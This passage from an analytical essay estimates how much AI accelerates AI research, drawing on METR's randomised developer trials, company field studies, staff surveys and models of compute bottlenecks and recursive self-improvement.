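AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as wordy, the company's real output has grown only 4.4-fold, and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than this, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was only 2.5 times the old level.

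Other code works but has little value. People at METR now build tools to visualise how the tasks in a project depend on one another, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. If AI makes such a job 25 times as fast, it is worth doing even when it is only 4% as valuable as ordinary coding. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 2.7, and the uplift to 1.6. Staff may also write more code than is useful because working with agents is fun, and some of the code goes into products instead of research.

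The uplift could also be higher. If AI makes the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, for example, the original 2.83 becomes 3.2. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 and thought the uplift was probably above 2, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. A range of 1.5 to 3 seems a fair reading of the eightfold figure, and line counts cannot narrow it much further.

### From faster researchers to better software

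Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's Mythos model, Greenblatt proposed a Cobb-Douglas formula for this step:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so a company whose researchers worked three times as fast, with three times the experiment compute, would make software progress three times as fast. If only the researchers get faster, the gain is smaller. A researcher uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the pace of software progress requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

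Greenblatt did not measure these exponents, and he considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. At 0.3, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the speed of software progress by less than 1.4, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 10. At 0.7, an uplift of 2.83 slightly more than doubles it. People who agree on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers could therefore still disagree about whether software progress there has doubled.

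With software responsible for two thirds of overall progress, as before, a software multiplier of 1.77 makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires a software multiplier of 2.5, and therefore a researcher uplift of about 5.3.

People easily confuse these two doublings. Anthropic's warning sign is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, which on Greenblatt's numbers requires an uplift of 5.3, but Kwa compared it with the uplift of 3.5. By Greenblatt's account, the AI Futures Project's model requires an uplift of about 8 for the same doubling.

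Anthropic seemed to have a much higher figure in mind. In the spring of 2026 it wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain, so if that meant researcher uplift, Anthropic's estimate was an uplift of about 40. This would fit a labour exponent of about 0.25, which is below even the low end of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and it seems more likely that the fourfold figure did not measure researcher uplift.

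### Working backwards from doubled progress

The same conversions can be used in reverse, to infer how much faster researchers are working from the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that capabilities there had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra then asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI caused the acceleration.

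AI's help speeds up only the software part of AI progress, so software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She weighted labour and experiment compute equally, which means software progress rises with the square root of labour, so she squared the multiplier to get a researcher uplift of 4 to 9. She then suggested a figure of around 10 to allow for easier ideas running out, with substantially more or less also plausible.

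That is nearly three times the 3.5 from Greenblatt's formula, but most of the gap comes from asking a different question. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Goal and assumptions | Software progress multiplier | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Double software progress, with a labour exponent of 0.55 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Double overall progress, two thirds of which comes from software | 2.5 | 5.3 |
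| The same, with a labour exponent of 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| The same, but with half of progress coming from software | 3 | 9 |
| Cotra's rough allowance for ideas getting harder to find | 2–3 | About 10 |

The last row needs more explanation. Greenblatt's formula gives the pace of progress at one moment and deliberately leaves out diminishing returns. Companies used to offset diminishing returns and keep progress steady by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. If progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, but hiring continues at about the same rate, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

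How quickly the uplift has to grow depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithms had been getting three times as efficient every year, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep up the same pace. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, algorithms are about 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. To continue at that pace, research effort has to be 2.5 × 1.5, or about 3.8, times what it would have been without AI. If experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, labour has to supply the whole increase, and the uplift needed is 3.8 squared, or about 14. After a full year at that pace, the uplift needed would be about 170.

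Nobody reports an uplift near 170. So if progress at Anthropic has been twice as fast for a year, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than assumed, experiment compute may have grown faster than before, or AI may have become the main cause of the faster progress only recently. Cotra's figure of 10 assumes several months of acceleration from AI, not a full year.

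Inferring researcher uplift from the overall acceleration of AI progress also magnifies any error in the acceleration estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If two thirds of progress comes from software and labour has an exponent of 0.5, that range implies researcher uplifts of about 2 to 16 times, before allowing for diminishing returns. Lifland and colleagues themselves estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would require an uplift of only about 4 times under the same assumptions.

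### Does computing power set the limit?

All these figures assume that faster researchers can get more out of the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts compute bottlenecks among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion. Progress depends on compute-heavy experiments, so beyond some point more research labour may be useless without more computing power.

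In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers imagined a company staffed by AIs that could do everything a remote worker can, but 30 times faster, with enough extra chips to run all the AIs. The researchers each recalled a real project that had taken them at least a month and estimated how much sooner they would have finished it at such a company. Most said the main limit was the time experiments take to run.

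Greenblatt thinks that better researchers would need fewer or smaller experiments. In the exchange with Newman, he guessed that the median employee of an AI company gets perhaps a tenth as much from a given amount of computing power as the best employee does. AIs much more capable than the best human might then make the same experiments more than 100 times as useful.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company that uses as much computing power in total as today's leaders but has fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with a vast, fast automated workforce to make far more. The argument shows that labour matters now, but not that adding more will keep helping as much. With computing power fixed, losing half the researchers could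 slow progress badly even if hiring many more would speed it up only a little.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to settle this by estimating σ between research labour and computing power, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have bought much more of it per employee. They did, and the paper estimated σ at about 2.6, which makes the two strong substitutes.

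But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, rather than just raw computing power. Those models have grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even though each calculation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

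Neither estimate deserves much weight, because there were only 27 observations and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

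The method also relies on companies dividing their budgets efficiently. If good researchers are so scarce that a company buys chips with money it would rather spend on people, its spending is weak evidence of how well one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

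Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the disagreement is over whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

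The effect of σ depends on how large researcher uplift becomes. The table shows the software progress multiplier for three values of σ, using Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute and holding experiment compute fixed.

| Researcher uplift | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 13 | 35 |

A modest speedup in early 2026 could not have shown whether compute is a bottleneck, because people who believe it is and people who don't would predict almost the same pace of software progress at the uplift that Kwa derived. At an uplift of 100, their predictions would differ by a factor of 16.

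With a σ of 0.5 and these weights, no amount of extra labour can make software progress more than about 2.2 times as fast. A 2.5-fold speedup from AI's help alone would therefore rule out a bottleneck that tight. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no sign of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, but this is evidence against a bottleneck only if experiment compute did not also grow faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips. Using Greenblatt's formula, he estimates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

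### When progress feeds on itself

The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion can keep accelerating progress only if research labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues summarise this balance in a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. If research labour doubles once and then stays constant, progress speeds up, then slows as ideas get harder to find. *r* is the number of times software quality doubles before progress returns to its original pace.

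Suppose that AI does all of the research. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. When *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the feedback fades.

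Chan and colleagues take their estimates from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three areas of AI research, where the central values of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average of the underlying parameters, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today's after about a year and a half. With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling might take around 15% longer than the last, so software would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

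The data do not rule out that slower outcome. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. If labour produced only 55% of the measured return, as Greenblatt's exponents suggest, the central values fall to between about 0.7 and 1.05. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they count researchers without allowing for ability, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

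Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, compute becomes a bottleneck and extra labour eventually stops adding to progress. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a condition for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, which applies even when AI does only part of the research, as it does now. The product of three quantities must exceed 1: how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort, how much better algorithms raise capabilities, and how much higher capabilities raise research productivity. With rough values for the first two, this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more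 productive. Reports of engineers' productivity since the launch of coding agents suggest about 9%. On those figures, the feedback loop has about 60% of the required strength, although it has been getting stronger.

The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same paper lists another estimate of ten times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the current 9%. At 2.5 times a year, the threshold would be 18%.

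A milder version of Amdahl's law applies in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which treats research as a collection of tasks that can't fully replace one another, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI means more copies working on the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need a person. In this model, Newman's last 10 activities would limit research only until AI learned to do them, so progress would depend on how quickly that happened. The model does not account for any shortage of experiment compute.

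Acceleration could also begin and then stop. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, especially those where a computer can quickly check the result. Suppose a company's computing costs come from two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper. Total costs fall quickly at first, but can't fall below the cost of the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes "growth spurts", and a year of doubled progress might be one.

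Even if the feedback loop faded, AI research would stay faster than before for a while. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation would accelerate software progress without an intelligence explosion, assuming that computing power keeps growing exponentially at a constant rate. Automated researchers would grow in number and ability much faster than a company can hire people. Someone who thinks AGI is only a few years of ordinary progress away can therefore have a short timeline without believing in an explosion, because a temporary speedup might be enough to reach AGI.

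## Randomised trials and field studies of programmers using AI

Every conversion in the previous section starts from a figure for how much faster people work with AI. The most direct way to measure this is to have programmers do a random half of their tasks without AI. METR did this in early 2025 and found that the programmers were slower with AI.

### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old, with more than a million lines of code. One participant, who writes as Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

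The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without, and reported how long each one took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

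Listing the tasks in advance kept AI from changing what counted as a task. Otherwise, AI could raise the number of finished tasks without more work getting done, for example by leading people to split their work into smaller pieces.

On the AI tasks, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best coding models available during the trial, which ran from February to June 2025.

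Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), a task speedup of 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure corrects for this. METR paid the developers $150 an hour with or without AI, so any incentive to work slowly applied to both groups of tasks.

Unlike METR's trial, earlier company trials had found that AI sped programmers up. For example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on an assigned task by about 21%. METR's programmers, by contrast, were working on code they had known for years.

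Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large and complicated. Much of what mattered was not written down. For example, one developer knew that a certain line had to stay so that the software would still work in an unusual old case, but the model lacked that information. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. Finally, they thought AI was helping, so they probably kept using it where it slowed them down. The trial was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

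Another popular explanation was that the developers lacked practice with the tool. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, and that the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with it got faster. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that developers in some earlier trials had no more experience with their tools and still got faster. He added that years of working with AI might make people worse at working without it. The measured speedup would then grow even if AI had not improved.

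### What the developers thought had happened

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. A 20% cut is a speedup of 1.25, which is about 1.5 times what the trial measured, or 1.3 to 1.7 times given the uncertainty in the measurement. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. They were further off than the developers, predicting average time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

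The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them. Their predictions correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said the work took less effort. If people judge their productivity partly by how tired they are, easier work will seem faster. Someone might also sensibly prefer the easier way even after learning it was slower.

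The factor of 1.5 comes from 16 people using one generation of tools on code that was unusually difficult for AI, so dividing every self-reported speedup by it would be a mistake. Still, the result shows that a group can honestly report a speedup of 1.25 when there is none. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between reported and measured speedups.

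### Who will work without AI?

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

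According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedup factors of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no speedup. It is slightly surprising that the new developers gained less, because their projects included smaller and younger ones, where AI would be expected to help more. The intervals overlap enough that the difference could be due to chance.

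The main problem was the selection effect described earlier, which arose because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks from the study. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. The table shows how each problem probably affected the measured speedup.

| Problem | Effect on the measured speedup |
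|---|---|
| Developers who expected the most from AI refused to take part | Too low |
| Developers held back tasks they wanted AI for | Too low |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low, because it probably made the first two problems worse |
| Some developers never finished tasks they had to do without AI | Too low if those were the slowest tasks |
| Some developers ran AI agents while working on something else | Too low if they counted the waiting time, too high if they left out time spent supervising |
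| The finished work differed in quality, documentation and tests | Too low if AI led to more thorough work, too high if it led to worse work |
| Developers chose kinds of task that suited AI | Can be higher than the gain in value |

A trial can miss most of a speedup if developers keep even a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three. With AI, the ten tasks take 66 hours instead of 100, a speedup of about 1.5. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, the remaining seven take 63 hours instead of 70, and the measured speedup is only about 1.1.

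This example may be realistic, since one participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup, and thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But METR says the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

But the lower bound depends on developers judging correctly where AI helps. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down, so a developer's unwillingness to work without AI does not prove that it speeds up their work.

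TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the experiment's public data. AI reduced the time taken by about 6% across all tasks, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The estimated saving also varied between developers, reaching 25% for the one who gained most.

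TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall time saving to about 20%, a speedup of 1.25. The adjustment can't be a real correction, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. If AI would have cut some of them from 20 hours to 2, TFD's calculation includes nothing like them.

The more useful AI becomes, the harder it will be to find people who will work without it, and the less typical those people will be. Higher pay and shorter trials would help. METR also considered having each participant use AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people would volunteer. If Rush is right that people lose the habit of working by hand, the programmers working without AI in a 2027 trial would be weaker than those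 in a 2025 trial.

One way around this is to compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8.

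This measures growth in the speedup, which is where short- and long-timeline forecasts differ most, but not how much either model helps compared with working by hand. The task is much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in a browser engine is. But it is only one task, and its result is easy to check by timing the script, so one would expect AI to improve fastest on this kind of work.

### Output at companies and on GitHub

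Researchers can follow thousands of programmers at work without asking any of them to give up AI, but it is then hard to estimate what they would have produced without it.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting the *pull requests* (sets of proposed code changes) that it merged into its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

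Other factors may have caused some of that increase. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% when a developer first started using AI, but it grew with use, and output had roughly doubled after nine months. Other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% to 42% over the whole period after adoption.

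The engineers don't seem to have met the company's public target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total number of pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, AI may use more lines for the same job, and nobody measured what the extra code was worth.

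The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as the company turned to automated review. Engineers did not have to undo changes more often than before, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality.

The study could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of more practice. As a check, the researchers added a fictitious model release in August 2025, when there was no real one, and it seemed to raise output as much as the real releases did. The developers also chose when to start using AI, and those who started early were already much more productive than the others.

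A similar comparison at Microsoft found a smaller gain. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated that engineers who adopted new coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Those engineers already had older AI tools, so the estimate measures the additional gain from better AI rather than the total gain from AI.

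The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), looked at more than the code developers wrote. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who use AI without saying so publicly.

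The study measured coding activity in *commits*, the bundles of changes programmers save as they work. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for people to use. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total app use did not increase.

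The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because the 30% covers only the two older kinds of tool, which raised commits by 140%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate any effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software. The gap between 140% and 30% is still very large.

Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing software, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ in the formulas above) of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes human effort a severe bottleneck. If 1% more code gave 0.5% more output at the next stage before AI, then with this σ and no change in human effort, even unlimited code would raise that output by only 26%.

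For simplicity, however, the model assumes that people don't shift time from writing code to reviewing it, whereas Kwa's calculation depends on such shifts. Another possible reason programmers release few of their extra projects is that AI made it easy to write software nobody needed. If so, better reviewing would not help.

### From ordinary programming to AI research

None of these studies followed people building frontier AI models, and the differences do not all point the same way.

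Several of the reasons for METR's slowdown should apply less at an AI company. In early 2025 Anthropic was only about four years old, so nobody there had worked on its code for as long as METR's average participant had on theirs. Much research code is also new, written for one experiment. A study by He and colleagues estimated a gain of 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. AI companies can also give their staff unreleased models and as much computing power as they can use. At He's company, which also put no limit on AI use, spending on Anthropic's coding agent rose about twentyfold per developer in nine months.

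Other parts of AI research look more like the work in METR's trial. The code that runs a large training job is complicated, mistakes in it are expensive, and engineers may know a lot about it that isn't written down. But the trial's tasks were short and well defined, and didn't include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. If AI helps less with that kind of work, a speedup in the trial would have overstated the speedup for a whole job.

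Releases are also a poor proxy for research results. A script for a single experiment doesn't need customers and often doesn't need a careful reviewer, so more of the gain from faster coding might carry through to research results than to releases on GitHub. But the experiment needs chips, unlike most open-source software.

Even taken at face value, the field studies imply modest effects on AI progress. If researchers spend half their time coding, and AI raises their coding output as much as it did at He's company, the formulas in the previous section give software progress about 1.1 times as fast using the cautious estimate of 1.46, and 1.2 times as fast using the raw doubling. *AI 2027* put the speedup at 1.5 times for early 2026. An AI company could well be far enough ahead of an ordinary software company to account for the difference, but studies of ordinary companies can't show whether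 it is.

### How people read the slowdown

METR's first trial became one of the best-known results about AI and work. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the dominant story that AI makes workplaces more efficient, and added that AI might offer diminishing returns for skilled workers. Others drew conclusions about AGI. One commenter in an online discussion of the trial wrote that a slowdown was not what you would expect in a scenario like *AI 2027*. The commenter cited this and several other disappointing results as reasons for lowering their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 45% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speedup.

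Other readers treated the result as specific to its time. Within days, Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* noted that the newer Claude 4 might or might not give a different result. One participant thought models had improved so much since February 2025 that it would be a mistake to still cite the slowdown three months later.

People then misread the follow-up in the opposite direction. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure was the estimate for ten returning developers. The interval around it included a slowdown, and METR itself considered the data unreliable.

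The second reading of the first trial is better. The slowdown surprised almost everyone, including the economists, and a result that both sides thought unlikely does little to favour either. Suppose someone thought a slowdown like this had a 10% chance if AGI was a few years away and a 15% chance if it was decades away. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would move them from even odds to 60% in favour of long timelines.

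Forecasters with short timelines had not predicted much of a speedup for that period. Jurkovic's range for the tools of 2022 to 2024 started at a speedup of 1.03, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from none. Short-timeline forecasts depended on the speedup growing, which a single measurement cannot show. The result counted against the view that AI was already making experienced programmers much faster, but few short timelines depended on that view.

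A slowdown in late 2026 would have been much stronger evidence. *AI 2027* predicts that research on algorithms will be going almost twice as fast by then, and Kokotajlo thought coding at the leading companies had already doubled in speed by the middle of the year. Both estimates would have been hard to defend if experienced staff at those companies had still taken 19% longer with AI.

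## What technical workers and AI company staff estimate for themselves

Nobody has published a trial in which staff at a leading AI company had to work without AI. Much of what outsiders know about the speedup there comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But surveys cost little, and a company can survey its staff about a model that nobody outside has used.

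### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI was helping them. The largest groups were academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87) and researchers (71).

METR mainly asked about the value of respondents' work, meaning what they, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. It asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers implied that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was a factor of 3.

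METR expected estimates of speed to be higher than estimates of value because of "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. It was surprised that the gap was not larger.

Answers to the value questions were also less consistent than they should have been. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. METR had also expected people to name more copies than months, since two people rarely get twice as much done as one, but they did not clearly do so. These medians range from a 40% gain from AI to a 100% gain, depending heavily on the question's wording.

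METR also asked about other years for one of the value questions. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial believed they had at that time, though the trial measured a slowdown. The respondents do different work from those developers, so their recollection may be right, but they may also have mistaken a slowdown for a speedup, as the developers did.

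The forecast for 2027 is surprisingly modest. Respondents estimated that the multiplier's excess over 1 more than tripled in the year to March 2026, but they expected it to grow by only half in the year after. If it doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding speed at the leading companies, it would grow more than fivefold in a year. Respondents may have good reasons to expect slower growth, or they may have extended the past year's gain in a straight line.

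The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. It discarded 10 of the original 359 responses for inconsistent answers. About two thirds of respondents triggered at least one of its warning flags, most often by reporting a breakdown of their working time that could not add up.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew how far off the developers' estimates had been in the 2025 trial. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. Their logs do show time savings on some tasks. METR (2026) collected 5,305 coding-agent sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The estimated time savings ranged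 from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Staff chose which tasks to give the agent, so large savings on those tasks are compatible with a small overall gain in value.

METR also examined the seven respondents who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. None of their cases clearly supported a tenfold gain in value. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions of what agents could do did not match its own experience. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

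METR also tried to check the answers against what people would give up to keep AI tools. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep them for a month. This sounds low for tools that double the value of a person's work, possibly because employers receive most of that value and METR had to estimate the salaries.

### Estimates from inside AI companies

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters asked researchers how much AI was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. They summarized the answers of four researchers at leading companies as 1.1 to 1.2. A fuller list they gave later had five answers, ranging from just over 1.05 to 2, with the lowest from someone who had left the leading companies. One of the forecasters thought the answers were probably too high, because at least two respondents seemed not to distinguish faster researchers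 from faster progress.

Anthropic has published more estimates than any other company, mostly in its *system cards*, the documents that describe how it tested each new model. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Each spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. The median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity. The mean was a factor of 3.2, so a few people must have given much higher figures.

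In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Opus 4.6 and deliberately included people who were not power users. Their estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.5 and a median that was again 2. Opus 4.6 may still have been more useful than Opus 4.5, since lighter users would probably have given lower figures for the older model.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it had not released publicly. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as they would have without AI. Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's essay that Anthropic had not said what it asked or how long people spent answering. His own guess for researcher uplift was about 1.55, and he thought that Anthropic employees who had thought about it in some detail would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

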